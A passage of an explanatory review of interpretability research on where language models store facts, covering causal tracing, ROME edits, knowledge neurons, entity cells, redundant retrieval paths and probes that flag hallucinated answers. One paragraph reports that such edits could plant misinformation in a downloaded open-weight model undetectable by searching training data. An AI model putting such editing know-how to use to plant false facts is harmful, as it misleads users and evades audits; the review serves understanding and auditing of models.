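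These are averages, and individual facts can differ. For a question about who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows" instead of the last word of the name. For Madame de Montesson, an eighteenth-century Frenchwoman, the model seems to have guessed where she died mainly from the title "Madame". A map like this one might interest someone judging an answer, since it suggests the model relied on a stereotype. But reading such maps takes expertise, and Meng and colleagues did not test whether they can be used to tell guesses from knowledge.

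### Rewriting a fact with ROME

If the middle feed-forward layers store the tower's location, changing the right parameters there should change the location the model gives. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites one fact in one layer.

ROME changes only the layer's second table, *W*. It treats the whole list of match scores inside the layer as a single key, which *W* turns into a single value. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, distinguish this reading from the one by Geva and colleagues, in which every neuron has a key of its own. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

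1. **Find the key.** The program runs the model on 50 short random openings, each followed by "Space Needle", and averages the list inside the layer at the last token of the name. Call the average *k*.
2. **Find the new value.** It searches for an output, *v*, that makes the model continue the prompt with "Paris". A second condition keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the tower remains a tower.
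3. **Change the table.** It replaces *W* with a new table that turns *k* into *v*:

> *W*ₙₑᵥ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

The term *v* − *Wk* is the difference between the output the researchers want and the table's current output. *C* summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text and steers the change away from patterns that many other keys share.

Editing one fact can also change the output for other subjects with similar keys, as a small example, again with invented numbers, shows. Let *W* be a single row, (1, 0), and leave out *C*. If the tower's key is (1, 2), the output is 1. Suppose "Paris" needs an output of 6. The formula adds 5 × (1, 2)/5 = (1, 2), so the new row is (2, 2), and the tower's key now gives 2 + 4 = 6. Another subject with the key (2, −1) gave 2 before and still gives 2. But a subject with the key (1, 1), which partly overlaps with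 the tower's, gave 1 before and now gives 4.

Meng and colleagues measured this with CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. For the 7,500 edits they tested on GPT-2 XL, the results in per cent were:

| | New answer more probable than the old one | Same, with the prompt reworded | Right answer still more probable for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
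| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME changed the intended fact as reliably as fine-tuning did and damaged far fewer neighbouring facts. The results were similar for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The test is lenient because it counts an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if a third answer is more probable than both.

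The edits worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that tracing had found the right place. Later researchers weakened that argument by showing that edits can succeed in layers that tracing does not single out.

An inserted fact also differs from one that a person has learned. It works in one direction only, so editing the Space Needle's location in the model does not change the model's answer when asked for Seattle's best-known landmark. The model may also generate false details that fit the edit. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he "was known for inventing the first vaccine".

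Meng and colleagues warn that people could use such edits to plant misinformation. If someone edits an open-weight model and uploads the altered copy, a search of the original training data will not reveal the planted claim, because it was never added there. Anyone relying on that search would also need to know that their copy has the same parameters as the developer's.

### From the subject to the answer

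Causal tracing shows which activations matter but not how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed that route in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts for each model, all of which it answered correctly. Applied to "The Space Needle is in downtown", their account has three stages:

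1. **The model builds up the subject.** Attention layers bring the words "Space" and "Needle" together at the last token of the name. Early feed-forward layers then load many of the tower's attributes there.
2. **The relation reaches the end of the prompt.** Attention carries the information that the prompt asks for a city to the last token.
3. **The model extracts the attribute.** Later attention layers use the relation to pick "Seattle" out of what the model has loaded about the tower.

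The researchers examined the loaded attributes by taking the activations at the subject's last token and applying the step that normally turns the final layer's activations into words. For "Iron Man", the most probable words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. That share fell by about 88 per cent when the researchers cancelled the output of ten early feed-forward layers at the subject's last token, and by less than 30 per cent when they cancelled attention layers.

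The model loads a set of associations, and some of them are wrong. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's top words included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A model could plausibly give a wrong answer by extracting one of the wrong associations, although the study covered only correct answers.

The evidence for the other two stages comes from blocking attention. Blocking attention from the last token to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking its attention to the other words of the prompt reduced it by 35 to 45 per cent. This second effect occurred in earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the last token before the subject's attributes do.

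In 68 per cent of the prompts, at least one attention layer's contribution at the last token in GPT-2 XL favoured the final answer above all other words. The feed-forward layers did this in 31 per cent. Before this step, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words at the subject.

Attention layers may also store part of the fact. Each layer has several heads, which move different kinds of information. In 30 per cent of these extractions in GPT-2 XL, and 39 per cent in GPT-J, a head's own parameters linked the subject to the answer. It is therefore too simple to say that feed-forward layers store facts and attention layers only copy them.

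Geva and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in these methods. Turning activations into words gives only an approximation, especially in early layers. Information can also get past a block if it moved to another token in an earlier layer. Several different tests support the three-stage account, which makes it more convincing than any one test would.

### Single neurons for facts and names

Some researchers have looked for facts in neurons, which are much smaller than a band of layers. In this field, a neuron is one key and its value. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) searched for neurons tied to single facts in BERT-base, an older Google model with 12 layers and about 110 million parameters. BERT fills in blanks, so they gave it sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank.

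For each neuron, they raised its activation in 20 steps from zero to its normal value and added up the estimated effect on the probability of "Dublin". They repeated this with several wordings of the same fact and kept only the neurons that scored highly for most of them, which removed neurons that responded to just one phrasing. This left about four "knowledge neurons" per fact.

Switching these neurons off lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. The knowledge neurons responded to meaning as well as to names. They were much more active for a sentence about "Dublin, the capital and largest city of Ireland" than for one that called Dublin an iconic destination in Ireland.

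But a 29 per cent fall leaves most of the probability in place, so these neurons contribute to a fact but don't contain all of it. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the neurons' values to insert a different answer, it became the model's top answer only 34 per cent of the time. The method also worked poorly on GPT-2 XL, where Meng and colleagues found that it made the false answer more probable than the true one in 28.7 per cent of cases, compared with 22.2 per cent before any edit.

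More recent research looks for neurons tied to a person or place rather than to a single fact. Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain has "grandmother cells", neurons that respond to one particular person. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for similar neurons, which they call entity cells, in language models. They tested seven models with roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters each, including Ai2's OLMo-7B, on 200 well-known people and places.

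To find a "cell" for Donald Trump among a model's neurons, researchers gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded the activation of every feed-forward neuron at the end of his name. For each neuron, they averaged the difference from its usual activation across the prompts, squared that average, and divided the result by the spread. A neuron that averages 10 units above normal scores 50 if the spread is 2 and 20 if the spread is 5. The neuron with the highest score is the candidate, so the method favours neurons that respond strongly whatever the prompt asks about Trump.

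In all seven models, most candidates were in the early layers. The clearest evidence that they affect recall came from Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, where 99 per cent of the candidates were in the first six of 28 layers. Yona and colleagues tested them in two ways:

- **Suppression.** They multiplied the activation of Barack Obama's cell by −3. On a scale where 1 is normal, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.12, while its recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 showed this kind of selective effect.
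- **Activation.** They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average activations of many entities, and switched on one cell. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was then among its top five next tokens 63.3 per cent of the time. With no cell or the wrong cell, the figure was 1.8 per cent.

The activation test is more impressive, because activating one neuron out of hundreds of thousands often made the model answer about a person the question did not name. The 63.3 per cent may be too high, though, since Yona and colleagues chose the strength of the activation separately for each entity. Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 pushes the model's activations in the opposite direction rather than only switching the neuron off, so a loss of recall does not show that the model normally needs that neuron.

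The same cell usually responded to misspellings of Obama's name. In other tests, cells responded to both "FBI" and the full name, and to "Paris" in several languages. This suggests that an entity cell represents the person or place rather than a string of letters. An auditor who found the Space Needle's cell would know where the model recognises the tower, but not which opening date it will give. The study covered only popular subjects, so it is unclear whether obscure ones have suitable cells. The evidence that the cells affect recall was weaker in the other six models.

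The knowledge neurons were in the top layers, the sites found by causal tracing were in the middle layers, and the entity cells were in the first few. The results differ partly because the researchers looked at different tokens. Dai and colleagues examined the blank, where the model produces its answer, while the other two groups found their sites at the subject's name. A model probably identifies the tower in early layers and determines the answer in later ones, so a single fact can have several "places".

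### How far the picture carries over

Much of the early evidence comes from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. Meng and colleagues also traced GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and found the same early site, although attention in the first layers played a larger part in those models.

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests on 17 models from several families, using 100 correctly answered CounterFact prompts. They present four small models in detail. Restoring early feed-forward layers helped most in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2, while restoring early attention layers helped most in Qwen 2.5 and a DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model is a version of Qwen, so its result does not independently confirm the Qwen result.

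The result for Qwen is also less certain than it looks. When Choe and colleagues kept the early attention layers corrupted, the effect of restoring other activations barely fell, which suggests that those layers matter little. They attribute this to the blocking method and report that switching the layers off entirely supports their conclusion. But that test measured how many of the model's top words related to the subject, not whether the model answered correctly.

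Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested a larger Qwen 2.5 model and found that early feed-forward layers mattered most, with attention in second place. Their main subject was a different kind of language model. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, often out of order, and each word can draw on text to its right as well as its left. They compared two of these with conventional models of similar size:

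| Model | Parameters | Layers that mattered most at the subject's last token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | Feed-forward | Meng and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Feed-forward | Choe and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | Attention | Choe and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | Feed-forward, then attention | Park and Jo |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | Feed-forward | Park and Jo |
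| LLaDA (diffusion) | 8 billion | Feed-forward, with a weaker peak | Park and Jo |
| Dream (diffusion) | 7 billion | Feed-forward, with a weaker peak, then attention | Park and Jo |

The diffusion models therefore use the same early site, but the effect is weaker and more spread out. This held even when Park and Jo compared only facts about which both models were equally confident. Dream started out as a copy of Qwen 2.5, so its agreement with Qwen may be partly inherited. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, so it is better evidence that the site does not depend on predicting text from left to right.

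ROME's editing formula depends even less on models sharing a design. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied it to a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model, which has no attention layers. The formula works there because it requires only a table of parameters that turns one list of numbers into another.

The kind of fact may limit these results more than the kind of model. Almost all the answers in CounterFact are a single token (about 98 per cent for LLaDA). Park and Jo found that edits to diffusion models worked well for such answers but much less well for longer ones such as "Inter Miami", a problem that a test with only single-token answers would have missed. The edit had prepared the model to fill in a completely blank answer, but not a half-finished one such as "Inter" followed by a blank. Preparing the model for half-finished answers as well recovered much of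 the lost performance.

Users ask for much more than one-word answers, and even short answers can involve different kinds of facts. Meng and colleagues say they did not investigate numerical knowledge, so their results for the Space Needle's city, "Seattle", may not hold for its date, "1962". The result for the city also changed with the wording of the prompt. Benz and colleagues traced "Seattle" in GPT-2 XL to layer 18 with one wording and to layer 14 with another.

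## Is the place these tools find really where the fact is stored?

Benz and colleagues got two different layers from two wordings of the Space Needle prompt, so either several layers store the tower's location or causal tracing measures something other than storage. Researchers who say "where" a fact is can mean four different things, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

| Meaning of "where" | Evidence that supports it | Example |
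|---|---|---|
| Information about the answer passes through this part | Restoring the part's activations brings the answer back | Causal tracing |
| Damage to this part destroys the answer | The model fails when researchers suppress or block the part | Suppressing the Obama cell |
| An edit to this part changes the answer | The model gives a new answer after researchers rewrite the part's parameters | ROME |
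| This part holds the fact and no other part does | Removing the part deletes the fact, however anyone asks for it | None of the experiments so far |

A trace can identify a part of the model that is needed to produce a fact but doesn't store it, just as cutting a lamp's cable puts out the light even though the cable doesn't generate electricity. An edit can change the model's answer while leaving the original fact in place. So if a developer claims to have deleted a private person's address from a model, neither a trace nor a successful edit is enough to prove it. An auditor needs evidence that no part of the model still holds the address.

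### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used ROME's success to support causal tracing, but they compared averages over many facts, and the two methods' results can agree on average even when they disagree for individual facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the methods fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J already got right.

For each fact, they measured how much of the right answer's lost probability came back when they restored five neighbouring feed-forward layers. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, one at a time, and scored the edit:

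> rewrite score = (probability of the new answer after the edit − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

For example, if an edit raises the probability of the false answer from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90. If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, and facts are best edited where they are stored, then facts with a strong trace at a layer should be easier to rewrite there.

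Edits were not more successful in the layers where tracing located the fact. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and a related method usually edit, yet the usual edits still worked.

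The ROME result is less striking than it looks, because almost every edit succeeded and there were few failures for tracing to predict. The average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

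The clearest link between tracing and editing came from an artificial task in which the researchers added noise to the subject, as in causal tracing, and trained the model to give the right answer anyway. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer would have worked better than using the trace to choose a layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, tracing can still correctly identify where information passes through, but a successful edit does not confirm that the fact was stored there. They tested two models with at most 6 billion parameters, on short English prompts, so the result may not hold for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

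Benz and colleagues give an example of overriding. They tracked which words GPT-2 XL's activations favoured at each layer after the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". In the unedited model, a word associated with South Africa first entered the top ten at layer 39 of 48. After they used ROME at layer 17 to change his birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was the top word by layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced the old fact, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. This was a single case, but it suggests that the edit gave the model a shortcut to "Germany" and may have left the original association in place.

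### Three wordings, three layers

Benz and colleagues also traced one fact about the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 XL using three prompts, each of which the model completed with "Paris":

- "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" led to layer 16.
- "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" led to layer 12.
- "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" led to layer 20.

Benz and colleagues chose these examples to demonstrate software for exploring models, so the examples are illustrations, not a systematic study. Other facts behaved similarly, although the results tended to fall in the same general region of the model. The researchers conclude that causal tracing may be unsuitable for locating a fact in a single layer, and say the variation needs thorough investigation.

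In the Space Needle prompts, "Seattle" was already among the model's ten most favoured words at layer 2 or 3, long before the layer that tracing identified. Both prompts ended in "downtown", and the early "Seattle" disappeared when the researchers moved that word to the start of the sentence. The model had probably associated "Seattle" with "downtown" before it used anything about the tower. Someone who inspected only the original prompts might have mistaken this association for early recall of the fact.

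### More than one route to an answer

If a fact depended on one layer, a model that skipped that layer should always fail. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for the smallest set of layers that still let a model answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), each on 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model had answered correctly with a single token.

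One of their examples is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German". The search works like this:

1. **Find where the work on the name can stop.** The program copies the activations for "Angela Merkel" from one layer into every later layer, so that those layers can't develop them further. It looks for the earliest layer at which the model still answers "German".
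2. **Prepare a decoy.** It runs the same prompt with "Bill Gates", for whom the answer is "English", and saves the activations for his name.
3. **Skip as many layers as possible.** It feeds Merkel's initial activations directly into a later layer and gives the skipped layers the activations for Gates. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the skipped layers. The program takes the longest jump that works and repeats the search from there.

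In the example, a jump straight to layer 5 failed, a jump to layer 4 worked, and the next jump reached layer 8. The result is a "path", a set of layers that together produce the answer, none of which can be dropped.

The researchers then let the search continue beyond the stopping point from step 1, to see whether deeper layers could do the same job. For about four in five prompts, they found a different path that also worked:

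| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the main path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Average layer where it ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Prompts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer where it ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The lengths count the initial activations as one step, so a typical main path used about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. In Qwen, 78.6 per cent of the main paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 33.1 per cent in Llama, so the "non-contiguous" in the paper's title fits Qwen better. For about a third of the prompts in each model, the researchers could join the start of the main path to the end of the alternative path and still get the right answer.

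Hochman and colleagues also checked that the activations at the name mattered. When they let a path finish and then replaced Merkel's activations with those for Gates in all later layers, the model failed in more than 94 per cent of cases. This shows where damage destroys an answer, but not which layer supplied the fact, because several layers had built up those activations. The finished activations were often not enough by themselves. When the researchers kept them but replaced everything earlier with the decoy, Llama failed on 44.5 per cent of the main paths and Qwen on 56.05 per cent.

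The alternative paths appear only when someone interferes with the model. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model normally uses these deeper layers, and that they may be leftovers from training. Where the paths end also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received Merkel's own most recent activations instead of those for Gates, the paths ended nearly four layers deeper in Llama and about three deeper in Qwen, although their length hardly changed. However, the search covers only a small share of the possible combinations, so it may have missed other paths.

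Redundancy would help explain why tracing does not predict where edits work. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds by changing a step the model needs, even if the fact is not stored in the edited layer. They did not edit any models, so this is still a hypothesis.

A model can combine several mechanisms in a single run to produce one answer. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three mechanisms each add 2 points to "Italy" and its nearest rival has 3. Switching off any one of them leaves "Italy" ahead by 4 to 3. A researcher who switched off one mechanism at a time would see no change in the answer and might conclude that none of them mattered, although together they produced it.

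### An attempt to work out the mechanism

One detailed attempt to reverse-engineer recall studied a very simple kind of fact, which sport an athlete plays. The researchers used Pythia 2.8B, an open model, and the names of 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football. They narrowed the lookup down to five early feed-forward layers, which turned a name into a sport with 86 per cent accuracy on a filtered set of athletes, but could not explain how the parameters in those layers did it. They gave up after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work.

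One plausible hypothesis was that the first layers convert each athlete's name into an arbitrary code, and the later layers look that code up. If so, nobody should be able to read the sport from the activations while the model is still producing the code. But a simple classifier predicted the sport more and more accurately throughout those early layers, so the model does not separate the two steps so neatly.

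There may be no tidy mechanism to find, because no rule connects the name "Tim Duncan" with basketball. A model has to memorise the pair, and nothing in training favours arranging memorised pairs in a way that people can follow. The study covered only 1,500 facts, while each of the five layers had about 10,000 neurons, so the data may have been too limited to reveal a pattern. Even so, the researchers could identify the group of layers that carried out the lookup, but not the parameters that held a particular athlete's sport.

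### What an edit leaves unchanged

If ROME replaced a fact at its source, the new version should appear wherever the model uses that fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this with synonyms and reversed statements in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* After one edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After another, it gave Rome as the capital of Canada but still described Ottawa as Canada's capital.

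In larger tests on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, ROME changed the intended statement 96 to 100 per cent of the time. The change carried over to synonyms in only 52 to 58 per cent of cases and to the reversed statement in 24 to 34 per cent. Edits also often fail to change facts that follow from the new one. Niu and colleagues cite earlier researchers who edited a model to say that the computer scientist Watts Humphrey got his degree from Harvard instead of Trinity College, then asked it which city he had studied in. Editing methods scored about 50 per cent on questions like this, compared with about 90 per cent when the researchers only reworded the original question.

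The reversed statements are weaker evidence against ROME than the synonyms. Language models that learn "A is B" in ordinary training often can't say what B is, a problem known as the reversal curse. A fact learned that way could therefore fail the same test, so the failure doesn't show that ROME edited the wrong place. With the synonyms, however, the unedited model recommended a dentist for both "toothache" and "tooth pain", and the two answers differed only after the edit.

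Niu and colleagues also questioned whether knowledge neurons have anything specifically to do with knowledge. They used Dai and colleagues' method to look for grammar in BERT, and it worked just as well. One neuron responded to "this" and "that", and another to "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less probable, but it also made "scattered" less probable, which isn't a plural word but tends to appear before plural nouns. Suppressing such neurons reversed BERT's choice between the correct and incorrect form in at most 5.2 per cent of cases.

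They conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of word use that don't amount to knowledge. Whether such patterns count as knowledge depends partly on the definition, but the example of "scattered" matters in practice because a neuron that appears to hold the Space Needle's date might respond to any text in which "1962" is likely, such as an article about the Cuban missile crisis.

A single edit can also damage much more than the fact it targets. When Benz and colleagues used ROME to change China's location to Antarctica in GPT-2 XL, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. This happens when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, and a corrected version of ROME avoids it.

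It is harder to show that a fact has been deleted than to show that an answer has changed. Researchers have recovered supposedly deleted facts from edited models by rewording the question or by reading the activations in intermediate layers. The spare paths that Hochman and colleagues found are one possible explanation, because blocking one route to a fact may leave another open. An auditor checking whether a private address has been deleted should therefore try many wordings and also inspect the activations. If these checks don't find the address, deletion is more plausible but still unproven.

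### Smaller units and better-chosen edits

Some researchers would reply that a whole layer is too coarse a unit, and that facts may still be stored in specific neurons. The best evidence for this is the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B. For 131 of the 200 entities tested, suppressing a single neuron selectively impaired recall for that entity. Post-training also left the map of entity cells nearly unchanged.

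Yona and colleagues describe these cells as access points to circuits spread across the model, not as the place where the facts are stored. Suppressing a cell may therefore stop the model from retrieving a fact that is still stored elsewhere. Suppressing Obama's cell affected many facts about him at once, so it can't hold only his birthplace. A cell may not even belong to a single entity, because the search picked the same one for "Japan" and "Empire of Japan".

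Localisation has also helped researchers edit models. Hase and colleagues point out that ROME works better on average when it edits at the last token of the subject, which causal tracing had singled out, than at other tokens. Tracing therefore helped with choosing which token to edit, even though it could not identify the best layer for an individual fact. This evidence also consists of averages, and they note that a fact-by-fact comparison would be more convincing.

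### If the location were perfect

Suppose a future tool found the exact 300 parameters that make OLMo write "1962", and showed that changing them removed the date from its answers however the question was worded. An auditor could then check whether a developer had deleted a fact. The auditor could also compare those parameters with the developer's original release to see whether someone had altered a downloaded copy.

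The auditor still couldn't use the tool to find out which documents OLMo learned the date from. Training on a museum page, a travel blog and a list of world's fairs may have adjusted the same parameters, which store the combined result without recording each document's contribution. To identify the documents, the auditor would need the training corpus and a reliable way to trace a fact learned in pre-training to its sources, which current attribution methods don't provide.

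Knowing where the date is stored also wouldn't show that it is right. If every page in the corpus had given 1964 instead, training could have stored that date in the same parameters. Meng and colleagues used ROME to write thousands of false statements into a middle layer of GPT-2 XL, one of the layers where they believed the model stored facts.

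## Can a model's internals show that an answer is unreliable?

The user with the Space Needle answer would benefit more from knowing whether the model had learned the date or was guessing than from knowing where the date is stored. Kalai and colleagues caught many wrong answers just by asking a model twice, which suggests that guesses leave some trace. Researchers with access to models' activations have looked for that trace there.

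### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Activations are hard to read directly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations of a layer as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original from that list. Its training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises every number that isn't zero. Each position in the long list is a feature. If *x* is the activations for one token, *aᵢ* the strength of feature *i*, and *dᵢ* a fixed list of numbers called its direction, then

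> *x* ≈ Σᵢ *aᵢdᵢ* + a constant

Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it. They can also strengthen the feature by adding more of its direction to *x*.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method on Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each feature by how much more often it was active on one group than on the other. A feature active on 90 per cent of unknown names and 5 per cent of known ones, for example, would score 85 points. To find features that worked for every kind of name, they ranked each one by its lowest score across the four categories.

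The best features were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one responded to LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Another responded to a made-up player, Wilson Brown, and two made-up titles, "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model's chat version decline to answer almost every time, and removing the feature's direction from the parameters made it decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The "unknown" feature also reduced later layers' attention to the name, from which they normally pick up facts about it.

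These interventions were large, about twice the size of the activations themselves, and their effects were weaker in two larger models. The features also describe the name rather than the answer. Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for features that predict wrong answers. The best one they found in an earlier Gemma model had an AUC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. This feature also responded to sentences such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation."

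### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They approximated its feed-forward layers with 30 million features and mapped which ones strengthen or suppress others. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the assistant said it could find no record of him. Without the chat format, the same model wrote that he plays pickleball. They explain the difference as follows:

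1. In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, whatever the question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them.
2. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features.
3. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

This can go wrong when the name is familiar but the requested detail is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors.

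Most of the other interventions fitted this account. Strengthening the "known answer" features made the model give Batkin a seemingly random sport, once chess. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes produced answers such as "Underspecified". But strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline that question, and the researchers generally had to change features far beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They estimate that their method gives "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from these successes. The study therefore shows one way a model can invent an answer, but not how often models do so this way.

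The Space Needle is famous, so if OLMo works in the same way, its "known entity" features would probably be active whether it wrote 1962 or 1964. To judge whether the answer is reliable, the user needs a signal about the date itself.

### Probes that score an answer

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. To build one that detects errors, researchers take three steps:

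1. **Label.** They have the model answer questions with known answers and mark each response right or wrong.
2. **Train.** They record the activations, *h*, at one token in one layer. A program then adjusts a list of weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*, until wrong answers score high and right ones low.
3. **Test.** They score answers to questions that the probe has not seen.

The score is a number between 0 and 1:

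> score = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

If, for example, *h* is (2, 1), *w* is (2, −1) and *b* is −1, the sum in the brackets is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 and the score is 0.88. A program that flags scores above 0.5 would flag this answer.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that a probe works best at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". On trivia questions answered by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, probes had an AUC of 0.85 at the answer and 0.71 at the last token, compared with 0.75 for the best method based on the model's output probabilities. For a Llama 3 model, probing at the answer had a much smaller advantage over output probabilities, 0.83 against 0.79.

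Orgad and colleagues then trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most probes did better than chance, but they rarely beat the model's output probabilities, which need no training. Transfer worked better between tasks that require similar skills, such as trivia and questions about film roles. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several task-specific signals of truth and no universal one. A developer who trained a probe on trivia would have to test it on questions about drug doses before relying on it for them.

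### Invented names and dates in long answers

People often ask for answers several paragraphs long, which mix true and false details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score each name, date and citation as the model writes it. To get labels, they had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web and mark each item as supported or not, and they counted items with too little evidence as hallucinated.

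The labels contain errors. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84 per cent. When the researchers planted false details in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught 80.6 per cent of them but also rejected 15.8 per cent of the unchanged details.

They compared two kinds of probe with three measures of the model's uncertainty. Perplexity measures how improbable the model found its own words, and entropy measures how widely it spread probability over possible next tokens. Semantic entropy measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. The simple probe leaves the model unchanged, while the adapted probe also trains small additions to the model's layers, which can alter what it writes. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, each cell gives the AUC and then the share of false items caught when the method wrongly flags 10 per cent of true ones:

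| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71; 30% | 0.64; 24% | 0.81; 50% |
| Entropy | 0.71; 30% | 0.65; 24% | 0.84; 55% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71; 39% | 0.60; 26% | 0.81; 55% |
| Simple probe | 0.87; 65% | 0.87; 65% | 0.95; 86% |
| Adapted probe | 0.90; 72% | 0.91; 71% | 0.98; 95% |

The medical result is encouraging because the probes were not trained on that set of questions. But the method targets invented items, and many errors involve real items that are connected wrongly. The sentence that credits Christopher Nolan with *Dune: Part Two* contains a real director and a real film, so a probe might miss the mistake.

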